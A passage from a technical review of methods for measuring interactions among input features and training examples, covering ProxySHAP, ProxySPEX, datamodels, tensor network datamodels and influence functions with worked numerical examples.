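The pair's total of 3 matches the Fourier result, in which the tree's pair coefficient of 0.75 gave an interaction of 4 × 0.75 = 3. The Banzhaf and Shapley indices differ on deeper trees. For example, an AND of four components is a tree whose only nonzero leaf is reached when all four are on. For a pair, a = 2 and b = 0, so this leaf contributes 1/4 to the Banzhaf index and 2!/3! = 1/3 to the Shapley index.

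Scoring one interaction takes a single pass over the tree's leaves, whereas converting a tree of depth d to Fourier coefficients can produce on the order of 4^d coefficients. That is 4,096 coefficients at depth 6, where a tree has at most 64 leaves, and about 17 million at depth 12, where it has at most 4,096 leaves. Thies and colleagues found their extraction faster by orders of magnitude. The formula also shows which interactions can be skipped. A path of six checks covers only 15 pairs, so 100 trees of depth 6 can give nonzero scores to at most 96,000 of the roughly 1.6 million pairs among 1,776 components.

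### The coefficients that ProxySPEX drops

Dropping small Fourier coefficients, as ProxySPEX does, hardly affects R², but it can noticeably change the interactions. Setting a coefficient of 0.05 to zero removes a Banzhaf interaction of 0.2 for a pair or 0.4 for a triple.

Thies and colleagues tested the effect of discarding small terms by raising ProxySPEX's threshold above the default of 95 per cent of the sum of squares. As the threshold approached 100 per cent, ProxySPEX's scores moved towards ProxySHAP's, but required much more computation. On COIL 2000, a dataset with 85 features, ProxySPEX still discarded more than 48 per cent of the coefficients at a threshold of 99.9 per cent, and its scores improved little. Much of ProxySHAP's advantage over ProxySPEX therefore seems to come from keeping everything in the trees, rather than from having better trees. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), a method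 for crediting the people who contributed training data to an image generator, also keeps the small terms, computing each contributor's Shapley value directly from boosted trees.

### Estimating what the trees missed

Even exact extraction gives only the interaction in the trees. ProxySHAP can optionally correct for this by estimating the interaction in the residual (the model's output minus the trees' prediction) and adding it to the score. The idea comes from RegressionMSR, a 2025 method for individual scores rather than interactions. R. Teal Witter, a co-author of ProxySHAP, developed it with two colleagues.

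In the film review, the residual is 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 with neither word on and −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5 with "fails" alone. It is 0 on the other two masks. The pair's interaction in the residual is

0 − 0 − (−0.5) + 0.5 = 1,

and adding this to the tree's 3 gives the true value of 4. The same step lowers the score of "fails" from 1.5 to 1.

This example uses all four masks. With more components, ProxySHAP has only a sample of the masks, so it estimates the residual's interactions as SHAP-IQ does, by reusing every run for every interaction. The residual is usually much smaller than the output, so these estimates are less noisy than if SHAP-IQ were applied to the output itself. In the earlier example with outputs of about 10, the standard error of a pair's score was 0.4 after 10,000 runs. If the trees leave a residual of about 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.02.

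### How fast the noise grows with order

Thies and colleagues proved how the variance of this estimate depends on the order of the interaction. Suppose the experimenter draws m masks, with every mask size equally likely, and the function never exceeds M in absolute value. The variance of an estimated Shapley interaction of order k is then at most on the order of

- M² log(n)/m for single components (k = 1), and
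- M² n^(k−1)/m for k of 2 or more.

When the method applies the estimate as a correction, M is the largest residual. The rate can't be improved in general. The variance of the estimate grows at this rate even for a function that outputs 1 on every mask, which has no interactions.

For 20, 100 and 1,000 components, n^(k−1) is 20, 100 and 1,000 for pairs, and 400, 10,000 and 1 million for triples. The proof also gives an exact expression for the bound, from which one can calculate how many runs guarantee a standard error of 0.1 when M = 1:

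| Components | Single scores | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 760 | about 5,800 | about 40,000 |
| 100 | about 1,050 | about 22,000 | about 580,000 |
| 1,000 | about 1,500 | about 200,000 | about 51 million |

These figures are for the worst case, in which the residual is close to its maximum on every mask. If the largest residual is 0.1 instead of 1, a hundredth of the runs is enough. With either residual, going from 20 to 1,000 components doubles the number of runs needed to correct single scores and multiplies the number needed to correct triples by more than a thousand.

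The correction helps only if it removes more error than it adds. Thies and colleagues checked this on 32 tabular datasets, where each component is a column of a table. With 35,000 runs, correcting pairs still reduced the error at 90 components. For triples, the correction made the scores worse in games with more than 30 components, even at large budgets. They recommend the correction when the number of components, n, is below 30, or when the budget is far larger than n^(k−1), where k is 2 for pairs and 3 for triples. In their experiments, medium-sized games met the second condition only above 10,000 runs, which for pairs among 90 components is more than a hundred times n^(k−1). If the same factor holds for larger games, correcting pairs among 1,000 components would take more than 100,000 runs, and correcting triples among 100 components would take more than a million.

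The rule of thumb for n below 30 also covers the Banzhaf index, although the variance for that index grows only with the square root of n. With 35,000 runs, the correction stopped improving Banzhaf pair scores at about 35 components, much earlier than for Shapley pairs. The variance bound doesn't explain this, because its exact expression is smaller for Banzhaf pairs than for Shapley pairs even at 20 components (42 versus 58). The trees' own Banzhaf scores may be more accurate, which would leave less to correct.

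The theorem assumes that the function is fixed before the masks are drawn. ProxySHAP breaks this assumption because it uses the same masks to fit the trees and to estimate the residual. Trees fit the masks they were trained on better than new ones, so the measured residuals tend to be too small. Using separate masks for the two steps would avoid the problem, but in the experiments it made the scores less accurate. The public version in shapiq leaves the correction off by default. As a compromise, it can fit the trees several times and measure each residual on masks left out of that fit.

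In principle, the correction could make up for the main weakness of greedy trees. If the trees missed the pair in the balanced double negative, its interaction of 4 would remain in the residual. If they captured everything else and the residuals came from new masks, 10,000 runs would give a standard error of at most 0.15 with 100 components and 0.45 with 1,000, so the pair would stand out. A three-way pattern of the same kind has an interaction of 8 or −8. Under the same conditions, its standard error would be at most 0.76 with 100 components but could reach 7 with 1,000, enough to obscure the triple's interaction.

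### Where the true interactions come from

The benchmark measures relative mean squared error, which is the sum of the squared errors in the interaction scores divided by the sum of the squared true scores. A method that returned zero for every interaction would score 1. The film review tree gives 3 for its only pair, where the true score is 4, so its relative error is 1/16, or about 0.06. A score a hundred times lower means the typical error is ten times smaller. For most datasets, Thies and colleagues average the result over 30 explained instances, such as reviews or rows of a table.

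The source of the true scores depends on the model:

| Model | Components | Source of the true interactions |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, classifying film reviews | 14 words | Every combination |
| Image classifiers | 14 regions (ResNet18), 16 patches (ViT), 16 or 20 patches (DINOv2) | Every combination |
| TabPFN, a neural network for tables | Up to 16 columns | Every combination |
| Graph neural networks, classifying molecules | 25 or 35 | An exact algorithm for such networks |
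| XGBoost and LightGBM, both boosted trees | 17 to 1,776 columns | The leaf formula |
| CLIP, matching images with captions | About 60 to 72 patches and words | None |

The language task has only 16,384 combinations, so a budget of 2,048 runs covers an eighth of them. For a text of 1,000 words, any feasible budget would cover almost none.

Three datasets have more than 1,000 components: QSAR TID11 (1,024), HIVA Agnostic (1,617) and Bioresponse (1,776). The model for all three is LightGBM, a set of boosted decision trees trained on tabular data. None of the models with known interactions is a large language model. The only models in the benchmark that read text are DistilBERT, the small classifier from the SPEX tests, which reads film reviews, and CLIP, which reads short captions.

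### Accuracy against ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ

ProxySPEX had previously been the most accurate method at small budgets, and KernelSHAP-IQ at large ones. Thies and colleagues report that ProxySHAP had lower errors than both across most datasets and budgets, often by several orders of magnitude. ProxySHAP also generally beat SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and permutation sampling. The paper presents the errors as curves and as maps of the most accurate method, without a table of values.

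The advantage is clearest for triples, where the version with boosted trees beat every older method on all datasets and at all budgets. For pairs, KernelSHAP-IQ was sometimes more accurate on datasets with roughly 30 features, such as Soybean, Ionosphere and Students Dropout, once it had enough runs. With more features, its regression soon requires too much computation to be practical.

ProxySHAP can also use a linear surrogate instead of trees, fitting one term per component and one per candidate interaction by ordinary regression. The linear version did better than the trees on several datasets, including Marketing Campaign, which has 25 features. Its computing time grows with n^(2k), so it suits pairwise interactions among a few dozen components.

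Shapiq's *ProxySHAP* example illustrates the method's precision on an easy problem. The function sums eight weighted components and adds 0.5 when the first two are both on. With 200 of the 256 possible masks and no correction, ProxySHAP estimates the pair's interaction as 0.50003. Its scores for single components are slightly less exact, for example 0.396 instead of 0.4 and −0.095 instead of −0.1. It also assigns 0.0016 to a pair that does not interact.

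There are two reasons for caution about the comparison with ProxySPEX. First, four of ProxySHAP's six authors also wrote the paper that introduced the benchmark library, and some of them had designed SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ and KernelSHAP-IQ. ProxySPEX is the only recent competitor from another group. Second, Thies and colleagues gave every tree-based method XGBoost's default settings so that all of them would start from the same trees, whereas ProxySPEX normally chooses its settings by cross-validation. This isolates the effect of how each method extracts interactions, but it doesn't show how ProxySPEX performs at its best.

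Their other experiments suggest that better settings would not have closed the gap. They tuned ProxySHAP's trees over 200 configurations with five-fold cross-validation, which takes about 1,000 fits but no extra runs of the model. For large games, the search often chose about 2,000 shallow trees instead of the default 100 trees of depth 6. Using 2,000 trees of depth 3 without a new search made ProxySHAP more accurate at every budget on the datasets with more than 1,000 features, but the same settings did not improve ProxySPEX.

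However, the success of shallow trees weakens one argument for ProxySHAP. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, and 4^d is only 64, so Fourier conversion takes little computation even in the worst case. Trees of depth 3 also can't represent interactions among four or more components.

The saving in time also matters less for slow models. Thies and colleagues calculated total running times for models that take 0, 1, 10 or 100 milliseconds per run. ProxySHAP was faster than ProxySPEX when runs took no time, but the difference shrank as runs became slower. At 100 milliseconds each, 10,000 runs alone take about 17 minutes. So for a large language model, the main benefit of ProxySHAP would be greater accuracy from the same runs.

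### Explaining how CLIP matches images and captions

CLIP's task centers on interactions between words and image patches. Thies and colleagues explained 200 image-caption pairs from the MS-COCO collection, using two versions of CLIP with different patch sizes. Captions had 10 to 30 text tokens, which gave most inputs about 60 to 72 components. They estimated second-order Faith-Banzhaf scores using between 1,000 and 100,000 model runs.

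ProxySHAP was compared with ProxySPEX and FIxLIP, a 2025 method for models like CLIP that uses linear regression to fit a score for each pair of components. With 60 to 72 components, this regression has 1,830 to 2,628 unknowns, so 1,000 runs are too few to determine them. Boosted trees don't need a separate term for every pair.

Since the true interactions are unknown, the main test measures whether the scores rank the components well. The experimenter adds components to an empty input, most important first, and records how fast CLIP's matching score rises. Next, the experimenter removes them from the full input in the same order and records how fast the score falls. A larger area between the two curves means a better ranking.

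ProxySHAP without the correction gave the best combination of ranking quality and computing time for both versions of CLIP. The correction did not improve the scores, which is consistent with the rule of thumb for games of this size. It also made ProxySHAP take about ten times as long, roughly as long as ProxySPEX. The uncorrected version was about as fast as FIxLIP.

A second test, on 30 inputs with 100 to 10,000 runs, measured how well the scores predict CLIP's outputs on 1,000 random masks. ProxySHAP beat FIxLIP when the number of runs was small, and it needed far fewer runs than ProxySPEX. This test's R² can't be compared with the values reported for SPEX and ProxySPEX, because its formula divides the squared error by the sum of the squared outputs without first subtracting the mean. For example, if half the outputs are 9 and half are 11, always guessing 10 scores 0.99 under this formula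 but 0 under the usual one.

FIxLIP can also collect outputs with less computation. CLIP processes the image and the caption separately before comparing them, so an experimenter can mask each one separately and pair every masked image with every masked caption. For the version with smaller patches, 1,000 runs provide about 280,000 outputs. ProxySHAP still helped at small budgets in this setting. However, most language models process all their input together, so this way of collecting outputs doesn't work for them.

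Both tests support using ProxySHAP on CLIP, but neither measures the error in its estimate of an individual interaction. A method can rank the components correctly and still give the wrong strength for the interaction between a particular word and patch.

### Trees that explain trees

One objection to the results for large games is that ProxySHAP uses trees to explain models that are themselves made of trees. In these games, switching off a column means replacing its value with the value from another row of the training data, and Thies and colleagues average the output over 50 such rows. For example, a tree in the model might check whether a person is over 40. If the explained row and the replacement row fall on the same side of that threshold, the result doesn't depend on the mask. If they fall on different sides, the result depends only on whether the age column is on. The value function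 is therefore itself a sum of trees that check which components are on, which is the kind of function ProxySHAP fits. With enough trees and data, the surrogate could match it perfectly, but this isn't guaranteed when the explained model is a neural network.

ProxySPEX has the same advantage, so the objection applies less to the comparison between ProxySHAP and ProxySPEX than to the comparison with KernelSHAP-IQ. The advantage doesn't always decide the result, since the linear surrogate succeeded on Marketing Campaign, where the model is also LightGBM.

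ProxySHAP also did well on TabPFN, DistilBERT, the image classifiers and the graph networks, none of which are trees. This is the best answer to the objection, because it makes it unlikely that the method works only on trees. But none of these networks had more than 35 components, and most had 20 or fewer, few enough for the older methods to be practical too. CLIP is the only neural network in the benchmark with more than 35, and its true interactions are unknown.

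The evidence that ProxySHAP finds accurate interactions among hundreds or thousands of components therefore comes entirely from boosted trees. Thies and colleagues suggest that their software can measure interactions in foundation models with billions of parameters. The benchmark does not show how large the errors would be for such models, and in particular whether these models contain interactions that greedily grown trees fail to detect.

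## Training examples: learning interactions from retrained models

When the components are training examples, each value of f requires training a new model, but that model can then be run on any number of test inputs. A single collection of retrained image classifiers can therefore explain every test image, whereas explaining a thousand film reviews requires running a language model on separate masks for each review. To limit the amount of training, the experiments either reuse a very large collection of models or divide the training data into a small number of groups.

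### Linear datamodels

*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) gave this approach its name. A datamodel is a surrogate that predicts a trained model's output on one fixed test input from the list of examples the model was trained on, without using their contents.

To build one, Ilyas and colleagues draw random subsets that contain a fixed share of the training set and train a model from scratch on each. They then record the margin on the test input (the correct class's logit minus the highest wrong one). Finally, they use LASSO to fit

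f̂(S) = θ₀ + Σ over i in S of θ_i,

where θ_i is the weight of training example i. LASSO suits the expectation that a given prediction depends on few training examples.

Their main test case is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They trained 300,000 copies of a small image classifier, ResNet-9, each on a subset containing half of the training images. Training one copy took 17 seconds on an A100 GPU, so training all of them took about a week on a machine with eight GPUs. Including the models for three other subset sizes, they trained more than three million models on CIFAR-10.

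The datamodels' predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins on subsets not used to fit them. The actual margins were averaged over 100 models per subset to reduce random variation from training. A harder test removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen images from the full training set, whereas the datamodels were fitted on random halves of it. The predicted and actual changes in the margin had a correlation of 0.96 in this test, and 0.90 on a set of satellite images.

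Ilyas and colleagues also used the weights to look for small groups of training images whose removal would make the classifier misclassify a test image. For about half of 300 test images, they estimated that removing 250 or fewer training images would be enough. When they retrained without the group chosen for each test image, the classifier misclassified that image in more than 90 per cent of cases. A surrogate without interactions can thus find groups that matter jointly, at least when each member also matters by itself.

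### How much a linear fit leaves for interactions

These correlations do not show how much of the variance is due to interactions. The correlation of 0.99 pools many test images, and some images are easier than others whatever the training subset, so part of it reflects differences between images. However, Ilyas and colleagues also plot three images individually, and each plot is close to a straight line.

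Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, proved that the squared error of the best linear datamodel equals the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of all sets with two or more members. They also found a way to estimate this sum without fitting a datamodel. It requires training pairs of models on subsets that overlap by a chosen amount, multiplying the two outputs, and averaging over many pairs. The average is

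h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …,

where ρ runs from 0 for independently drawn subsets to 1 for identical ones, and B_k is the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of order k. The value at ρ = 0 gives B₀, the slope there gives B₁, and the value at ρ = 1 gives the total. Subtracting B₀ and B₁ from the total leaves the part due to interactions. The number of models this takes depends on the desired precision but not on the size of the training set.

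Saunshi and colleagues estimated that interactions made up less than a tenth of the total for almost half of 1,000 test examples. But their total includes B₀, the square of the average output, which doesn't measure how the output varies. If the margin averages 5 and has a variance of 1, the interaction share can't exceed 1/26, even if interactions cause all the variation. Including B₀ also shrinks the interaction share for examples that models get confidently right or wrong, which are the examples where Saunshi and colleagues report the best linear fit. Interactions could therefore still cause a large share of the variance.

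Whether interactions appear also depends on which output is measured. Suppose a test image has 20 close relatives in the training set, and a model classifies it correctly only if it has seen at least 11 of them. If each relative is present with probability 3/4, removing one lowers the chance of a correct answer by about 0.015 on average, which adds up to 0.15 for ten. Removing those ten together lowers it by 0.99. Saunshi and colleagues analyse a smoother version of this example, in which the probability of a correct answer follows an S-shaped curve as more relatives are present. The log-odds then increase linearly with the number of relatives, with no interactions. They suggest that linear datamodels may work well partly because Ilyas and colleagues fitted margins, which resemble log-odds, rather than probabilities.

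Linear predictions are also most accurate when few training examples are removed. *MAGIC* (2025) calculates a weight for each example by differentiating through training. Its predictions rank the outcomes of retraining almost perfectly when a random 1 per cent of the data is removed, but less well at 20 per cent. *MAGIC* attributes the decline to curvature, meaning that an example's effect changes as other examples are removed.

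With only a few components, researchers can directly measure how much of the variance in accuracy is due to interactions. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) sorted arithmetic exercises by number of operators, from two to five, and split each kind randomly in half. They trained models on all 256 combinations of these eight groups, with three random seeds. Interactions accounted for up to 66 per cent of the variance in accuracy during training, and about 22 per cent at the end.

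Some interactions changed sign during training. The two halves of the five-operator exercises were synergistic around the time the models learned to solve such problems, but redundant by the end of training, with a Banzhaf interaction of about −0.20. One possible reason is that half the exercises were too few at first but enough later. Two sets of training data may therefore be synergistic only for a particular length of training.

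### ProxySPEX on 50,000 training images

Butler and colleagues looked for interactions among CIFAR-10 training images. They reused the 300,000 models that Ilyas and colleagues had trained on random halves of the data, so they didn't have to train new ones. They chose 60 test images at random, six from each class, and applied ProxySPEX to the recorded margins.

In Butler and colleagues' budget rule, α·n·log₂(n), 300,000 models for 50,000 components correspond to an α of about 0.38, compared with 2 to 8 for text and captioned images. They present the low α as evidence that ProxySPEX needs few runs, but it would show this only if the interactions ProxySPEX found were correct.

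There are about 1.25 billion pairs of training images and 21 trillion triples. To choose examples to display, Butler and colleagues converted the Fourier coefficients into Möbius coefficients and applied the following rule separately to pairs and triples:

| Training images in the set | Synergistic | Redundant |
|---|---|---|
| All from the test image's class | Most positive coefficient | Most negative coefficient |
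| At least one from another class | Most negative coefficient | Most positive coefficient |

In each column, they kept whichever of the two sets had the larger coefficient in absolute terms.

The signs are reversed in the second row because images from other classes usually lower the margin. If the test image shows a frog, two training images of birds may each make the model slightly less sure that it is a frog. If together they lower the margin by more than the sum of their separate effects, they reinforce each other, so the rule counts them as synergistic even though the interaction in f is negative. The reasoning is less clear for mixed sets. If a frog image raises the margin and a bird image lowers it, a negative interaction between them is not clearly either synergy or redundancy.

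Butler and colleagues warn that the rule is a heuristic that "does not perfectly isolate synergy". In one of their examples, the supposedly synergistic pair for a frog consists of redundant bird images. They attribute this to strong higher-order interactions involving the same birds.

This can happen because the analysis uses Möbius coefficients. The Möbius coefficient of a pair is 4 times the sum of its own Fourier coefficient and those of all larger sets that contain the pair. It describes a model trained on only those two images, but each model in the experiment was trained on 25,000. The Banzhaf interaction would have been a more natural choice because it averages over training sets like the ones in the experiment.

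Butler and colleagues offer only pictures as evidence that the interactions are real. They show the strongest synergistic and redundant pairs for 30 of the test images, and triples for the six test images with the strongest triples. Many of the redundant images look like the test image, as one would expect. But they report no R² or other accuracy score for CIFAR-10 and no comparison with the linear datamodel. They could have provided both without any new training by setting aside some of the 300,000 models for testing.

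A numerical check matters because the search covers so many candidates. Suppose the margin has a standard deviation of 1 and no pair interacts. Estimating each pair's Banzhaf interaction by averaging over the 300,000 models would give a standard error of about 0.007, and the largest of the 1.25 billion estimates would be about 0.045 by chance. ProxySPEX doesn't estimate every pair this way, but its trees also choose splits from a very large number of possibilities. The strongest pair it returns could therefore be partly or wholly noise, and a reader can't tell from the pictures.

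### Interaction degree and tensor rank

Heidari and colleagues reduce the number of components by including or excluding whole groups of training examples. They also assume low tensor rank instead of assuming that few interactions are large.

Let z_j be 1 if group j is in the training set and 0 otherwise. Any value function of d groups is a sum over sets of groups, where each term is the set's Möbius coefficient multiplied by the z's of the groups in that set. The interaction degree is the size of the largest set with a nonzero coefficient. A linear datamodel has degree at most 1, and a model with pair terms has degree at most 2.

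Tensor rank measures complexity in another way. The 2^d values of f form a tensor, which is a table with d dimensions and two entries along each. Its CP rank (named after two older terms for the same decomposition) is the smallest number R for which

f(z) = Σ from r = 1 to R of Π over all j of (α_rj + β_rj z_j).

Each of the R products contains one factor per group. The function z₁z₂…z_d, which is 1 only if every group is present, has the highest possible degree, d, but it is a single product, so its rank is 1. Degree and rank can also differ in the opposite direction:

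| Function of d groups | Interaction degree | CP rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if all groups are present (AND) | d | 1 |
| 1 if at least one group is present (OR) | d | 2 |
| Sum of separate effects | 1 | d |

The OR function equals 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)…(1 − z_d), which is two products if the constant 1 counts as one. SPEX can miss such a function, but a low-rank surrogate can represent it with a few numbers. A sum of 24 separate effects has rank 24, although two large products that nearly cancel can approximate it closely.

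Heidari and colleagues use two forms of the surrogate. The first, TNDM-CP, is the sum of products above and has 2dR adjustable numbers. With 24 groups and a rank of 4, it has 192, whereas a model with a separate coefficient for every interaction up to order 3 would have 2,324.

The second form, TNDM-TT, uses a tensor train. Each group has two small matrices, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent. The prediction is the product of the matching matrices in a fixed order, with a row at the start and a column at the end so that the result is a single number. The multiplication carries a few numbers from one group to the next. A plain sum requires carrying only two, a constant 1 and the total so far, so a tensor train of rank 2 is enough for any number of groups.

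The order of the groups matters for a tensor train but not for the CP form. If three groups that teach the same fact are adjacent, the train only has to carry information about whether any of them was present across a few positions. If they are scattered among groups that teach other facts, the train has to carry this information for several facts at once, and each additional fact can double the rank needed.

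Both forms are fitted to the outcomes of the trained models by gradient descent, and the rank is chosen using validation subsets. The interactions can then be calculated without further training. In the CP form, the Banzhaf interaction of a set T is the sum of R products. In the r-th product, the factor for each member j of T is β_rj, and the factor for every other j is its average, α_rj + β_rj/2.

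For example, the film review function with "never" and "fails" is 4(z₁ − 1/4)(z₂ − 1/4) − 1/4. The product contributes 4 × 1 = 4 to the pair and the constant contributes nothing, so the interaction is 4, as before.

Similar surrogates exist for input features. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) reports speed-ups of 25 to 1,000 times over KernelSHAP-IQ on tabular data, at similar accuracy. *Interaction Tensor SHAP* (Hasegawa and Okada, 2025) proves that Shapley-Taylor interactions can be computed efficiently from a tensor train but are intractable for tensor networks in general.

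### Groups that teach the steps of a calculation

The main test of tensor network datamodels is an arithmetic task that Heidari and colleagues designed to contain strong interactions. A small transformer starts from a number and adds three amounts in turn, such as 4, then 7, then 3, modulo 31. Symbols stand for the amounts, and the model has to learn what each symbol means from its training data.

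In the version with 24 groups, every model learns one of the three steps from background data. A different set of three interchangeable groups teaches each of the other two steps, so the model needs at least one group from each set to solve the problem. The groups within a set are redundant, and the two sets are synergistic. The ideal function has an interaction degree of 6 but a CP rank of 4, and with the groups in a suitable order, a tensor train needs a rank of at most 2.

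Heidari and colleagues trained a model from scratch on each of 1,024 random subsets, about 0.006 per cent of the 16.8 million possible. They measured the log-probability of the correct final answer for ten sequences of steps. The table gives the prediction error on 256 unseen subsets as a share of the variance (1 − R²). The last column gives the error in predicting what happens when all three groups that teach one step are removed from the full training set.

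| Datamodel | Error, 512 subsets | Error, 1,024 subsets | Joint-removal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| All terms up to order 2 | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| All terms up to order 3 | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.87 |
| Selected terms up to order 3 | 0.635 | 0.271 | 6.29 |
| RBF kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| TNDM-CP | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
| TNDM-TT | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

The RBF kernel predicts the outcome for a new subset from the outcomes for similar subsets, without a separate term for each interaction. It was the best of the older methods, but its error with 1,024 subsets was larger than that of either tensor model with 512. With 256 subsets, the tensor train's lead was much smaller, with an error of 0.472 compared with 0.562 for the RBF kernel.

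The joint-removal column shows that a model can fit random subsets well and still predict joint removal poorly. The model with selected terms was almost as accurate as the RBF kernel on random subsets, but it had by far the largest error when the three groups were removed together from an otherwise complete training set. Random subsets are rarely close to the full set, so this model had learned little about the effects of small removals from it.

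Heidari and colleagues built the task to have low rank, so these results show that the method works when its main assumption holds. The tensor train also had help, because one of the two group orders it could choose from was based on which groups teach which step, which a user would rarely know for real data. TNDM-CP did almost as well without this help. A third low-rank form, which arranges the groups in a tree, had an error of 0.766, worse than the linear datamodel, so a low-rank surrogate can fail even when the true function has low rank. The comparison leaves out boosted trees, so it is unknown whether ProxySPEX or ProxySHAP would have done as well.

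### Recovering triples that belong together

A version with 12 groups tests both whether the surrogate predicts well and whether it finds the right interactions. The training groups teach all three steps, with two interchangeable groups for each. For every sequence of steps, 8 of the 220 possible triples therefore contain one group for each step.

Heidari and colleagues ranked all triples by the absolute value of the predicted Möbius coefficient and calculated the ranking's average precision. This score is 1 if all complete triples come first, and about 0.04 for a random ranking. None of the models used for fitting had been trained on exactly three groups.

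With 160 new subsets, the largest number tested, the tensor train scored 0.76, compared with 0.32 for the model with all terms up to order 3 and 0.09 for the RBF kernel. With 48 or 64 subsets, the model with terms up to order 3 was slightly ahead. The scores are averages over only two random seeds, but the tensor train's two scores with 160 subsets were close, at 0.78 and 0.75.

Recovering the interactions more accurately did not lead to better choices of training data. When each method recommended sets of four groups, the RBF kernel and the model with terms up to order 3 always picked sets that covered all three steps, and the tensor train did so 98 per cent of the time. Someone who only wants a good training set may not need to recover the interactions accurately.

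### Fine-tuned language models

Outside the arithmetic tasks, the advantage is smaller and less consistent. In the Sport–Music experiment, Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, on documents about sports and music. The documents form ten groups, arranged in five pairs that each match one sport with one type of music. They did 96 fine-tuning runs, covering 88 different subsets.

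On held-out subsets, R² was 0.579 for the linear datamodel, 0.565 for a model with all pair terms, and 0.668 for a single TNDM-CP. Averaging several tensor fits of different ranks raised it to 0.734. These R² values are averages over 15 splits of the same 88 subsets, so they don't measure how much the results would vary with newly trained models. The fit also depends on its random starting point, and a variant that picked the best of eight fits reached only 0.616.

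Heidari and colleagues expected the strongest interactions to be between the sport and the music of each pair. TNDM-CP made better predictions than a model with ordinary pair terms, but both models found four of the five expected interactions.

The AG News experiment used news articles on four topics and a smaller model, RoBERTa. The eight groups of articles differed in features such as length, duplicates and wrong labels. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on all 256 combinations of groups, with six sizes of adapter (the small set of weights that this kind of fine-tuning changes) and three seeds, for a total of 4,608 runs. Because they had tested every combination, they could calculate exact Shapley and Banzhaf values for each group.

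With outcomes from 128 of the 256 subsets, the tensor train had a median relative error of 0.163 for Banzhaf values, and the linear datamodel had 0.170. For Shapley values, their errors were 0.329 and 0.356, but KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values directly, had an error of 0.123. Taking all budgets together, the RBF kernel and models with only low-order terms did better than the tensor models at every adapter size. Heidari and colleagues note that ordinary text classification may not have the structure their method assumes.

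Another experiment measured errors in the pair interactions themselves. The components were ten groups of training data for a simple classifier that takes as input the internal representations of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller language model that was kept fixed. Using all 1,024 combinations of groups as the reference, the typical error for a pair was 0.230 for the linear datamodel (which assigns no interactions), 0.062 for the tensor train and 0.019 for the RBF kernel. Modelling interactions clearly helped here, but the RBF kernel estimated them more accurately than the tensor train.

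*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) also supports kernels as an alternative. It uses gradients to reduce the computation needed to obtain outcomes, and reports a 25 per cent higher correlation with leave-one-out effects than existing methods, in about the time it takes to fit a linear surrogate. Leave-one-out effects concern single components, however, so this result is evidence that nonlinear surrogates improve individual scores but doesn't show whether they find the right interactions.

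### From 50,000 examples to a few groups

The two approaches work with very different components:

| Experiment | Components | Models trained | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 images | 300,000 | 1.25 billion |
| Arithmetic, 24 groups | 24 groups | about 4,000 | 276 |
| Sport–Music | 10 groups | 96 | 45 |
| AG News | 8 groups | 4,608 | 28 |

The figure for the 24-group task includes the models used for testing and the repetition of the whole experiment with three seeds.

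Grouping makes the search manageable, but the experiment cannot detect interactions between examples in the same group, because they are always included in training or left out together. For example, it can detect that two near-duplicates are redundant only if they are in different groups, and the redundancy then appears as one between the groups. The results therefore depend on how the data is divided. In the arithmetic and Sport–Music experiments, Heidari and colleagues created the groups around the interactions they expected to find.

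The only experiment with hundreds of components involved no retraining. Heidari and colleagues placed worked examples in the prompt of Qwen2.5-1.5B, four at a time from a set of 500. When fitted to 800 combinations, the tensor models were about as accurate as the RBF kernel on questions about coin flips and slightly less accurate on school mathematics problems, despite their large advantage in the 24-group task.

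For individual training examples, the main obstacle is still the compute needed for retraining. Retraining was feasible on CIFAR-10 because a model took 17 seconds to train. If one fine-tuning run of a language model took an hour on a single GPU, 300,000 runs would take 34 years of GPU time.

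## Training examples: estimating pair effects from gradients

Influence functions use the gradients of a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining. Researchers usually score a group of examples by adding up their influences, which assumes that the examples don't interact. Some newer methods add a term for each pair.

### How an influence function works

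Training looks for parameters that minimise the average loss over N examples. At the minimum, the gradients of the individual losses cancel out. Removing an example upsets this balance, and the parameters shift until the remaining gradients cancel out again. An influence function estimates the shift as u_i/N, where

u_i = H⁻¹ g_i.

Here g_i is the gradient of example i's loss, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The loss rises quickly in directions where the Hessian is large, so the parameters shift less in those directions.

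Multiplying the shift by the slope of a target f, such as the loss on a test example, gives the influence:

change in f ≈ (1/N) ∇f · u_i.

The estimate assumes that the parameters shift in proportion to the weight removed and that f changes in proportion to the shift. Both assumptions are reasonable for one example among thousands, but less so for a large group.

### Two near-duplicates

Suppose a model learns a single number θ from ten training values y by minimising the average of ½(θ − y)². Eight of the values are 0, and the other two, which are near-duplicates, are both 10, so the model learns θ = 2. The test value is also 10, so the test loss is ½(2 − 10)² = 32.

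In this model, H is 1, each near-duplicate has u = 2 − 10 = −8, and the slope of the test loss is also −8. The influence function therefore predicts that removing one near-duplicate lowers θ by 0.8 and raises the test loss by 6.4. Adding the two effects gives a predicted increase of 12.8 for removing both.

Retraining without one near-duplicate lowers θ to 1.11 and raises the loss by 7.5. Retraining without both lowers θ to 0 and raises the loss by 18. The sum of their influences underestimates this second increase by 5.2. Of this error, 2.2 comes from underestimating the two separate effects, and the other 3.0 is the interaction. The near-duplicates are redundant, because removing one raises the loss less when the other remains.

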